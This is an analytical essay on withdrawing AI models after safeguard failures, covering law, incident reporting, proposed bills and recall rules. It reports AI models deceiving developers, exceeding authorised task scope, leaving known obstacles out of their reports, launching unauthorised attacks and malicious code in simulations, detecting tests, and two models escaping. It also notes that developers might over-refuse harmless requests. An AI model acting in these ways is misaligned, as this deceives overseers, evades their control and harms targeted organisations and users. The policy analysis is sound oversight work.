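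Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter, is the closest precedent for a withdrawal over broken safeguards. Microsoft voluntarily took it offline within a day because users had got past its limits, in what the company called a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. But Tay was a free experiment with no business customers, and its offensive messages were public and embarrassing. A jailbreak that helps with weapons is usually private, so it doesn't put the developer under the same pressure.

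No developer is publicly known to have voluntarily withdrawn a model because someone bypassed its safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because it was ordered to. OpenAI learned before launch that the UK institute had jailbroken GPT-5.5, and it patched the model. A company might have withdrawn a model quietly and given another reason, though that would be hard with a popular model.

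The lack of examples is only modest evidence about what companies would do. Anthropic first released a model under its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so the relevant history is about a year and a half long. Nobody has publicly shown that a jailbreak in that period led to a catastrophe or came close to one. Developers may not have faced a break that was serious enough to warrant withdrawal and that they couldn't patch. Still, every incentive described above works against withdrawal, and no company has shown that it would withdraw a model despite them.

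### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to introduce in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting what it had done.

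CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes the delay as OpenAI's own choice, and Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral". The timing was embarrassing because it came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks governments, not private companies, should be making it.

This decision differed from withdrawing a model after a jailbreak, because the fault lay in the model's own behaviour and nobody had broken its safeguards. No customer had built a product on GPT-6.1 Astra or grown fond of it, and no attacker had saved its outputs. OpenAI could also keep most of what it had paid for, because it planned to use the same base model for later versions.

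By contrast, there is no sign that OpenAI considered withdrawing its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. The UK's AI Security Institute published tests of that model on the day OpenAI confirmed its decision. Jackson reports that in simulations it carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, created fake identities to deceive developers, and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

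This may be consistent, since GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on the two evaluations Jain mentioned. But bad results seem to have different consequences before and after a launch. Doubt about an unreleased model is a reason to wait, and customers keep the model they already have in the meantime. Once a model has launched, it stays on sale while the company investigates, and someone has to make the case for withdrawing it.

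Even withholding a model from sale doesn't remove the risks posed by its own actions or by poor internal security. OpenAI still had GPT-6.1 Astra on its own computers, and Jackson notes that agents running inside the company had repeatedly targeted outside organisations.

The delay was short. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, between two and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. By Mowshowitz's account of the card, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds similar to one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, although the tests may have been different. OpenAI has therefore shown that it has a standard for releasing models, but outsiders can't easily tell what it is.

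OpenAI also found before the launch that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz thought this solved only part of the problem. The stakes are higher than for GPT-5.5 because GPT-6.2 Astra meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reserves that level for models that, with suitable tools and access, could find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks largely by themselves. If someone breaks GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards badly enough, OpenAI will have to decide whether to withdraw a model that customers already use.

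## Which laws allow a released model to be withdrawn?

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model. The United States has no such law, and in June 2026 it used export controls instead. Three states have passed laws on frontier models, but they mainly require companies to publish their plans, report incidents or undergo audits. Several bills in Congress would give the federal government the power to stop a dangerous model.

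### The European Commission

The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for those that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under the text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, it may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A full investigation could have four steps:

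1. The Commission asks for documents and sets a deadline, as AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91* explains.
2. The AI Office evaluates the model. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
3. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.
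4. The Commission requests a measure.

Article 93 oddly requires more evidence for asking a developer to reduce a risk than for withdrawal, which is harsher. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". A withdrawal request only has to be "necessary and appropriate", as every request under the article must be. A developer would probably argue in court that a withdrawal without an evaluation was disproportionate, so the Commission has good reason to evaluate first unless the danger is obvious. Article 93 sets no deadline for the Commission or the developer.

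Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties themselves, so the Commission could not have used them in the Fable 5 dispute in June. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but the consolidated text of July 27 shows no change to Article 93. The Commission does not appear to have asked anyone to withdraw a model yet.

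A more immediate duty comes from the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory must keep monitoring a model after release and may supply it only while the risks are acceptable. If they become unacceptable, the company must act, and the listed measures include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model where necessary. It must also update its report to the AI Office when something, such as a serious incident or near miss, materially undermines its case for release.

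Although Anthropic dropped the promise to "de-deploy" from its own policy in February 2026, it still has a version of that duty in Europe. The duty leaves a lot of room for judgement because each company defines acceptable risk in its own safety framework. But the AI Office can question the company's reasoning, so enforcement isn't left entirely to the company.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. The rules also cover political content, so regulators would not need to show that a jailbreak could help anyone build a weapon.

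The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot order one off the market.

### The export control letter

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department does not publish these letters and had used them fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

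Bloomberg obtained and published the letter to Anthropic on June 16. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in it:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

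Both grounds require a finding about the technology and who might obtain it, not about safeguards as such. A jailbreak matters only as a way for them to obtain it. The government therefore did not have to establish how serious the jailbreak was, and no rule required it to restore access after a fix. Anthropic got no hearing before the order took effect.

The letter covered only foreigners, so a developer that verifies nationality could obey an identical letter and still serve an American attacker. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the directive also did not stop an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner.

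### Is using a model an export?

The main legal question is whether giving someone access to a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. But users of Fable 5 only send prompts and receive answers, without seeing the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a "considerable stretch" to call this a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology.

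BIS had also taken this view of cloud software in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access and would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power.

The government's first possible reply is that a foreign laboratory could copy a model by distillation, so giving the laboratory access is partly like handing over the model. *Harvard Law Review* answers that a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule exempts that version.

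The second reply is that the models' answers may themselves count as technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this definition arguably covers answers that help with cyberattacks. This reading avoids the problem of release, because the user does receive the answers. But the department imposed the licence requirement on the two models, not on a class of answers, and it did not identify the controlled items those answers would help someone make.

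The argument from outputs is the better of the two, but it more easily justifies blocking certain answers than banning all foreign use. Rozenshtein writes that a blanket ban would also depend on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

The military intelligence ground also fits the letter poorly. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign spies. But the regulation names particular countries, while the letter applied to every foreign person, a scope the firm calls unprecedented.

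Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best case for the government. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. This is a good argument for having a fast emergency power, but a much weaker argument that Congress had already granted one.

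A court may never settle the matter. Congress exempted export control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, so a challenger must make a more basic claim, such as that officials exceeded their legal authority or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on June 23, argued that the order exceeded the government's authority, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

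The Treasury's sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category in its control list to publish the technical features that concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models the rules covered, but the question about remote access would remain.

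### The voluntary schemes

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up the voluntary review before release but created no power to recall a model. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the White House had disclaimed mandatory licensing, and criticises officials for turning ten days later to the "fastest and least answerable instrument" they had.

A voluntary review can still strongly affect a launch. On June 26, while Fable 5 was offline, another developer released new models only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The company could have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It called the limited release a "short-term step".

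The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with the president on September 29, is voluntary too. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors may find weak safeguards that a company has missed or played down, but a voluntary accord gives no official the legal authority to take a model off the market.

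### The state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do not give any state official a specific power to halt a deployment. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

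According to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a legislative analysis, an earlier and stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state board to oversee such models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and SB 53 left out the prohibition.

SB 53 makes some company promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the developer fails to follow it. This applies to Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers hacking, so the company could face a penalty for neglecting a safeguard it described there.

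The penalty is small, since a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. A developer can also avoid liability by promising less, because keeping a model on sale after its safeguards are broken does not violate a framework that never committed the developer to withdraw it. The developer may also revise its framework, as long as it publishes material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

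### Must a developer report a jailbreak?

A jailbreak that has not led to harm is generally not a reportable incident. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophe, theft of weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours for critical safety incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act*, by The Paypers (November 2026).

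California's definition of catastrophe covers a model's expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. This gap matters for models like Fable 5. If a criminal personally directed an attack and used a jailbroken model as an assistant, the damage might not count as a catastrophe, however large it was.

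The federal FRONTIER Act would close that gap, judging by the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published in July. The differences are easiest to see case by case:

| Event | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights | Report within 5 days | Report only if death or injury results | Report |
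| People use a jailbroken model in a cyberattack that causes a catastrophe | Report within 2 days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | Probably no report if people directed the attack | Report |
| A tester finds a serious jailbreak and nobody has used it | No incident report, but the developer may have to update its model report | No report | No incident report, but a large developer must report catastrophic risk from its models |

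A regulator could therefore learn of a dangerous jailbreak only after someone had used it, unless the developer or the finder chose to report it. Anthropic has promised to tell US officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. The FRONTIER Act's separate duty to report risks would legally require similar reports, but only if the developer judged that the jailbreak posed a catastrophic risk.

### Bills in Congress

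In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) complains that the US government has only "blunt tools", such as emergency export controls and closed-door pressure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would give it a more regular procedure. A fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, followed a July incident in which two OpenAI models escaped, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). None of the four bills was law in early December 2026.

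| Bill | Who could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Commerce Department | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Block dangerous models, and require approval before any advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue emergency halting orders, and block releases that seem unacceptably dangerous |
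| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm |

The AI Kill Switch Act would also require developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems. A company with a hosted model can mostly do this already, but the requirement might force it to settle in advance how its cloud partners would cooperate.

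The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe would mean at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed outside verifier, which would have 72 hours to refer the case to the secretary if it found such a risk.

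In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. Renewal would require a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

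This procedure would have changed how officials handled the June dispute more than how long it lasted. Fable 5 was offline for less than 19 days, so the government could have kept it offline that whole time under a provisional order. But officials would have had to put in writing what they feared and what Anthropic had to do, instead of leaving the company to guess.

The government might also have failed to meet the standard. Under the July version, help with weapons counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's researchers had obtained nothing of that kind. The government would have had to argue that the same gap exposed more dangerous abilities, and defend that claim at a hearing.

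The July version would have made these orders the only way for a federal body to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though officials might still have tried to use export controls by citing concern about foreign intelligence services. It would also have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The revised bill does not override stronger state laws, and neither do the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts.

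The MONITOR Act would mainly put pressure on the decision to release a model. Hashim and colleagues think it would effectively formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Its emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, so for more than a year the government could be able to stop a model without the new testing system meant to inform its decisions.

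Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, supports a blocking power in principle. Rozenshtein reports that, days before the June letter, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. Blocking training would not affect a model already on sale, so the June proposal is more relevant here. It would require an outside assessment before the government acted, and the report on Amazon's findings would probably not have been enough by itself.

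## Would a strict withdrawal rule make releases safer?

A rule that withdrew a model after any confirmed break in its safeguards would fill a gap, because no such break now automatically ends a release. But testers find breaks so often that the rule could keep frontier models offline for much of the year, and it would give companies a reason to stop looking for flaws. A rule that withdrew a model only when a serious break stayed unrepaired past a deadline would keep most of the benefit with much smaller drawbacks.

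The idea of recalling a dangerous model is older than the Fable 5 dispute. O'Brien and colleagues mention a 2023 Senate hearing at which Amodei, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed the need for ways to recall such models.

### Three possible rules

Under a strict rule, the developer must stop offering the model after any confirmed break and may offer it again once the break is repaired. Under a repair rule, the developer can keep selling the model while fixing the flaw. Under a graded rule, the response depends on how severe the break is, and the developer must withdraw the model if the severity reaches a level set in advance.

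| Event | Strict rule | Repair rule | Graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trick that unlocks one harmless answer | Offline until patched | Stays on sale | Stays on sale |
| The Fable 5 bypass of June 2026 | Offline until patched | Stays on sale | Stays on sale, if Anthropic's tests were right |
| A universal hacking jailbreak, repaired in two days | Offline for two days | Stays on sale | Probably offline for two days |
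| A universal weapons jailbreak that nobody can repair | Offline indefinitely | Stays on sale | Offline indefinitely |

The repair rule has a lot in its favour. Defenders and other honest users keep their tools, attackers have no reason to move to a model with weaker safeguards, and the developer can watch who uses the technique and close their accounts. Without any withdrawal, OpenAI's months of repairs with the UK institute made its biology safeguards harder to break. The rule's drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that the model stays on sale however bad the break is and however long it lasts.

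CNAS makes the best case for grading. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, because it has shifted before. The two agencies would also run a standing process for assessing new jailbreaks, so that officials would not have to improvise one in a crisis. If a jailbreak lets more people attack computer systems, the government could also help the likely targets strengthen their defences, which would protect them even against attackers who had already got what they wanted from the model.

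### When should permission lapse?

The argument for the strict rule is that, without it, a release announcement can give people false reassurance. When a company says that a model is dangerous but that its safeguards make it acceptable to sell, most people will assume this holds for as long as the model is on sale. If the safeguards can fail without any consequence for the release, the announcement describes only the situation at launch.

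Anthropic wrote on June 12 that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models". This implies that a bad enough safeguard failure would make Fable 5 riskier than those models. The company rejected a narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall but did not describe the kind of jailbreak that would justify one.

This is a good argument for having some way to end a release, but it doesn't justify ending one at the first break unless the developer had claimed that nobody would break the safeguards. A developer that promised only rare breaks and quick repairs should lose its permission if a repair is late or breaks happen much more often than it forecast.

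### How long would models be offline?

If Claude Opus 4 had gone offline whenever attackers had a public universal jailbreak, customers could have lost access to it for as many as 36 to 73 days a year, according to a rough estimate based on Anthropic's forecast for the model.

Narrow breaks are more common. Suppose testers confirm one after every four days of service, on average, and each repair takes two days. The model would be offline a third of the time, and few businesses would build anything on it. If each repair took an hour, the model would be offline about 1% of the time.

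Anthropic's warning that such a standard would "essentially halt" new deployments is therefore right unless developers can repair safeguards quickly. No developer has shown that it can reliably patch classifiers within an hour, and a single break it couldn't repair would turn the rule into a ban on that model.

### Would developers invest more before launch?

A strict withdrawal rule gives developers a reason to spend more on safeguards, but only to the extent that better safeguards make withdrawal less likely. Almost every model's safeguards are broken in some way, so spending more may do little to prevent withdrawal.

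Suppose a withdrawal costs $500 million, and better safeguards lower the chance that anyone ever finds a break from 99% to 95%. Under the strict rule, those safeguards save the developer an expected $20 million. Suppose they also lower the chance of a serious break that the developer can't repair in time from 50% to 10%. Under a rule that withdraws models only for such breaks, the same safeguards are worth $200 million. In this example the more lenient rule gives ten times the incentive. (The figures are invented, and the sum ignores repeated breaks. A strict rule would also reward a developer for making breaks less frequent and repairs faster.)

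There is little direct evidence, because no country has had a strict withdrawal rule for AI models. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections suggest that conditions on release lead to investment in safeguards, since the company built them under a policy that made release depend on them. It is harder to tell whether the promise to withdraw a model had any additional effect.

Software security offers a partial comparison. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) found that a software company lost about 0.6% of its market value, on average, when someone announced a flaw in its product. The loss was larger if the flaw was severe or the company had no patch ready. So investors already punish flaws roughly as a graded rule would. Software companies still sell products with serious flaws, so a penalty of that size is not enough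 to prevent them.

Developers could also avoid breaks with little effort by blocking more harmless requests. Katie Moussouris feared that American companies would react this way to the Fable 5 suspension. A rule that penalised breaks but not false refusals would encourage this response.

### Would people still look for flaws?

For decades, security researchers and software companies have argued about whether publishing flaws does more good than harm. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. By the team's count, companies took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw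 in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018.

These results support a repair rule with a deadline and some publicity. They are weaker evidence about a strict withdrawal rule, because none of those companies had to stop selling a product when someone reported a flaw. A jailbreak is also riskier to publish than a software flaw, since a developer can't be sure that a retrained classifier will stop every variation. If an AI developer missed a repair deadline, the public notice would therefore have to disclose that the safeguards had been broken without revealing the technique.

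Under a strict rule, a developer would have to withdraw its model each time its own testers broke the safeguards. Anthropic's automated red-teaming system, which by October 2026 was finding jailbreaks at least as well as its bug bounty participants, would threaten the company's revenue. A company could respond by testing less, imposing tighter confidentiality agreements on outsiders, or disputing whether each break counted as confirmed.

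Aviation regulators face a similar problem with pilots, who know about their own mistakes but could lose their licences by admitting them. In the United States, pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it to NASA within ten days. A withdrawal rule could likewise give developers more time to act on breaks they find and report themselves. The extra time would be safe only if there were no sign that attackers had found the same technique.

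### Hostile reports

In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bet St. Jude's shares would fall and then published the claims. The shares fell about 5% that day. US regulators later confirmed some of the flaws, and a 2017 recall covered about 465,000 pacemakers. Patients kept their pacemakers and had the software updated at a clinic, because surgery to replace the device was riskier than the flaw.

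The people who exposed the flaws stood to profit from the damage, but some of the flaws were real, so regulators could not ignore hostile reports. An AI rule would face the same problem. If any confirmed jailbreak halted sales, a jailbreak of a leading model could be worth far more to a rival or investor than a bug bounty. Amazon, which reported the Fable 5 bypass, competes with Anthropic and invests in it, but there is no good evidence that it wanted to harm the company.

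A neutral tester could reduce this problem by reproducing every report and trying the technique on all comparable models, as CNAS proposes. A company that reported a jailbreak of a rival's model would then risk having its own model withdrawn. A graded rule also makes minor breaks much less useful for harming a rival.

### The temptation to deny a problem

According to GovAI, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy partly because of the temptation to deny that a model had crossed a threshold.

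In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. The nonprofit METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

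The public version left out doubts that readers would have wanted to know. This isn't evidence of dishonesty, since Anthropic did think the figure was probably below two. But a company with a profitable product at stake would have a much stronger reason to interpret uncertain results in its own favour. The danger is greatest if the company itself decides whether the rule applies.

### Nuclear reactors and stock exchanges

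O'Brien and colleagues compare shutting down an AI model to emergency shutdowns in nuclear power and finance.

A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically (a "scram") when instruments show that its power, pressure or another quantity has passed a set limit. Operators can also shut it down by hand. In the United States, the plant's owner normally investigates the cause and decides when to restart. But if the reactor exceeded a safety limit in its licence, the owner must wait for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to authorise a restart.

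A jailbreak is even more like a failure of a reactor's safety equipment. A reactor's licence conditions list the equipment that has to work and how long the reactor may run without it. A common limit for a failed backup diesel generator is 72 hours. An operator who can't repair the generator in that time must shut down the reactor, even if nothing is wrong with the reactor itself. The regulator approves the time limit in advance, so nobody has to negotiate it during an emergency.

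The comparison with reactors is limited because a generator doesn't face an intelligent opponent who keeps trying new ways to break it. Operators can also test whether a generator works, while a developer may not learn for weeks that someone has a jailbreak. Shutting down a reactor removes the hazard, but an attacker who loses access to one AI model can often use another.

On US stock exchanges, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The exchanges apply these limits automatically under rules approved by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

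In January 2016, China's regulators began pausing stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. These triggers were too sensitive because both were close to the normal movements of a volatile market, and traders may have rushed to sell before trading stopped. The market closed early on two of the first four days, once after less than half an hour, and regulators then suspended the system. A strict withdrawal rule might fail for the same reason, since ordinary jailbreaks would trigger it constantly and regulators would come under pressure to abandon it.

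Everyone can see the same value for a share index immediately, but people can argue for weeks about how severe a jailbreak is. A short pause in trading may also calm a market by itself. A jailbroken model is just as vulnerable after 15 minutes offline unless someone has repaired it, so its return has to depend on a repair.

### Who should decide?

The developer can act fastest and knows the model best, but it also loses the most from a withdrawal. Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it produced fabricated information. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many other products depend on it. They suggest automating some restrictions so that developers reliably follow thresholds set in advance.

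A regulator can overrule an unwilling company. But the US government has never published the assessment behind its June order, and the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it issued the order. A regulator with this power would need technical staff, a duty to give reasons and a quick appeals process.

Independent assessors could supply some of the expertise. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. Anthropic had already announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture that includes testing safeguards, and it wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility".

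Amodei has compared such assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced METR's access, but the objection still seems right. METR can investigate and publish, but it has no announced power to stop a deployment, whereas bank supervisors have the backing of a regulator with legal powers.

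Publishing puts pressure on a company, but redactions weaken that pressure. The nonprofit METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A dispute over a jailbreak would raise a similar problem, because the best evidence would be a working attack, which nobody should publish.

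The arrangements at OpenAI are narrower. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. None of the announced projects examines whether outsiders can jailbreak a product on sale. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

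The terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, no power over deployments. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally.

Transluce can take disputes about its access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. A similar route for reports of serious jailbreaks would help by getting the evidence to people above the staff who approved the release, although the committee could still decide to do nothing.

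Assessors may be better suited to judging jailbreaks than to much of their current work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Jailbreaks are easier to check because an assessor can reproduce one, time it, try it on other models and test the repair. Measuring how much a jailbreak would help someone make a biological weapon remains difficult.

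Keeping assessors independent is harder. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but it still needs the company's permission to work there. An assessor whose finding could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars would need funding and access that the developer couldn't cut off.

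The best arrangement is probably to divide the work. The developer would apply temporary restrictions at once, an independent assessor would establish the facts, and a regulator could order a withdrawal if the developer refused. In the United States, this would need legislation like the FRONTIER Act.

### What would a workable clause contain?

A company could put most of the following in its own policy, though a law would make it harder to drop.

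- **Trigger:** An independent tester reproduces a break that gives attackers significant help they couldn't get from other tools without a jailbreak. If nobody can measure that help in time, as is likely with biological weapons, the developer treats the break as serious. A long run of lesser breaks also counts, because it suggests that the safeguards are weaker than the developer claimed at launch.
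- **Clock:** The deadline runs from the developer's receipt of a credible report, so that it can't gain time by delaying confirmation. The length depends on how much risk the developer accepted at launch and how quickly the break adds to it. A powerful hacking jailbreak might allow only days, while one that helps only with long weapons projects might allow weeks.
- **Interim measure:** Within hours, the developer blocks the affected subject, sends those requests to a model that lacks the dangerous ability, or limits access to vetted users. If this brings the risk back to the accepted level, the developer can take longer over a permanent repair. If it doesn't, and the deadline passes, the developer withdraws the model.
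- **Decider:** The assessor rules on whether the trigger has been met and whether the repair works. The developer can appeal to the regulator, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.
- **Condition of return:** The assessor tries the original technique and new variations of it on the repaired model. The model has to meet the standard that justified its launch, not resist every possible jailbreak. The assessor also has a deadline, so that a slow review can't become a ban. If the developer supplies a copy that doesn't work properly, as OpenAI did when the UK institute tried to check GPT-5.5, the deadline is extended.
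- **Public notice:** Within a few days, the developer announces that a serious break has occurred, how severe it is, what restrictions apply and when the deadline expires. It keeps the technique secret until the repair is in place. Customers then have time to arrange a replacement, which Netlify and others did not have in June.
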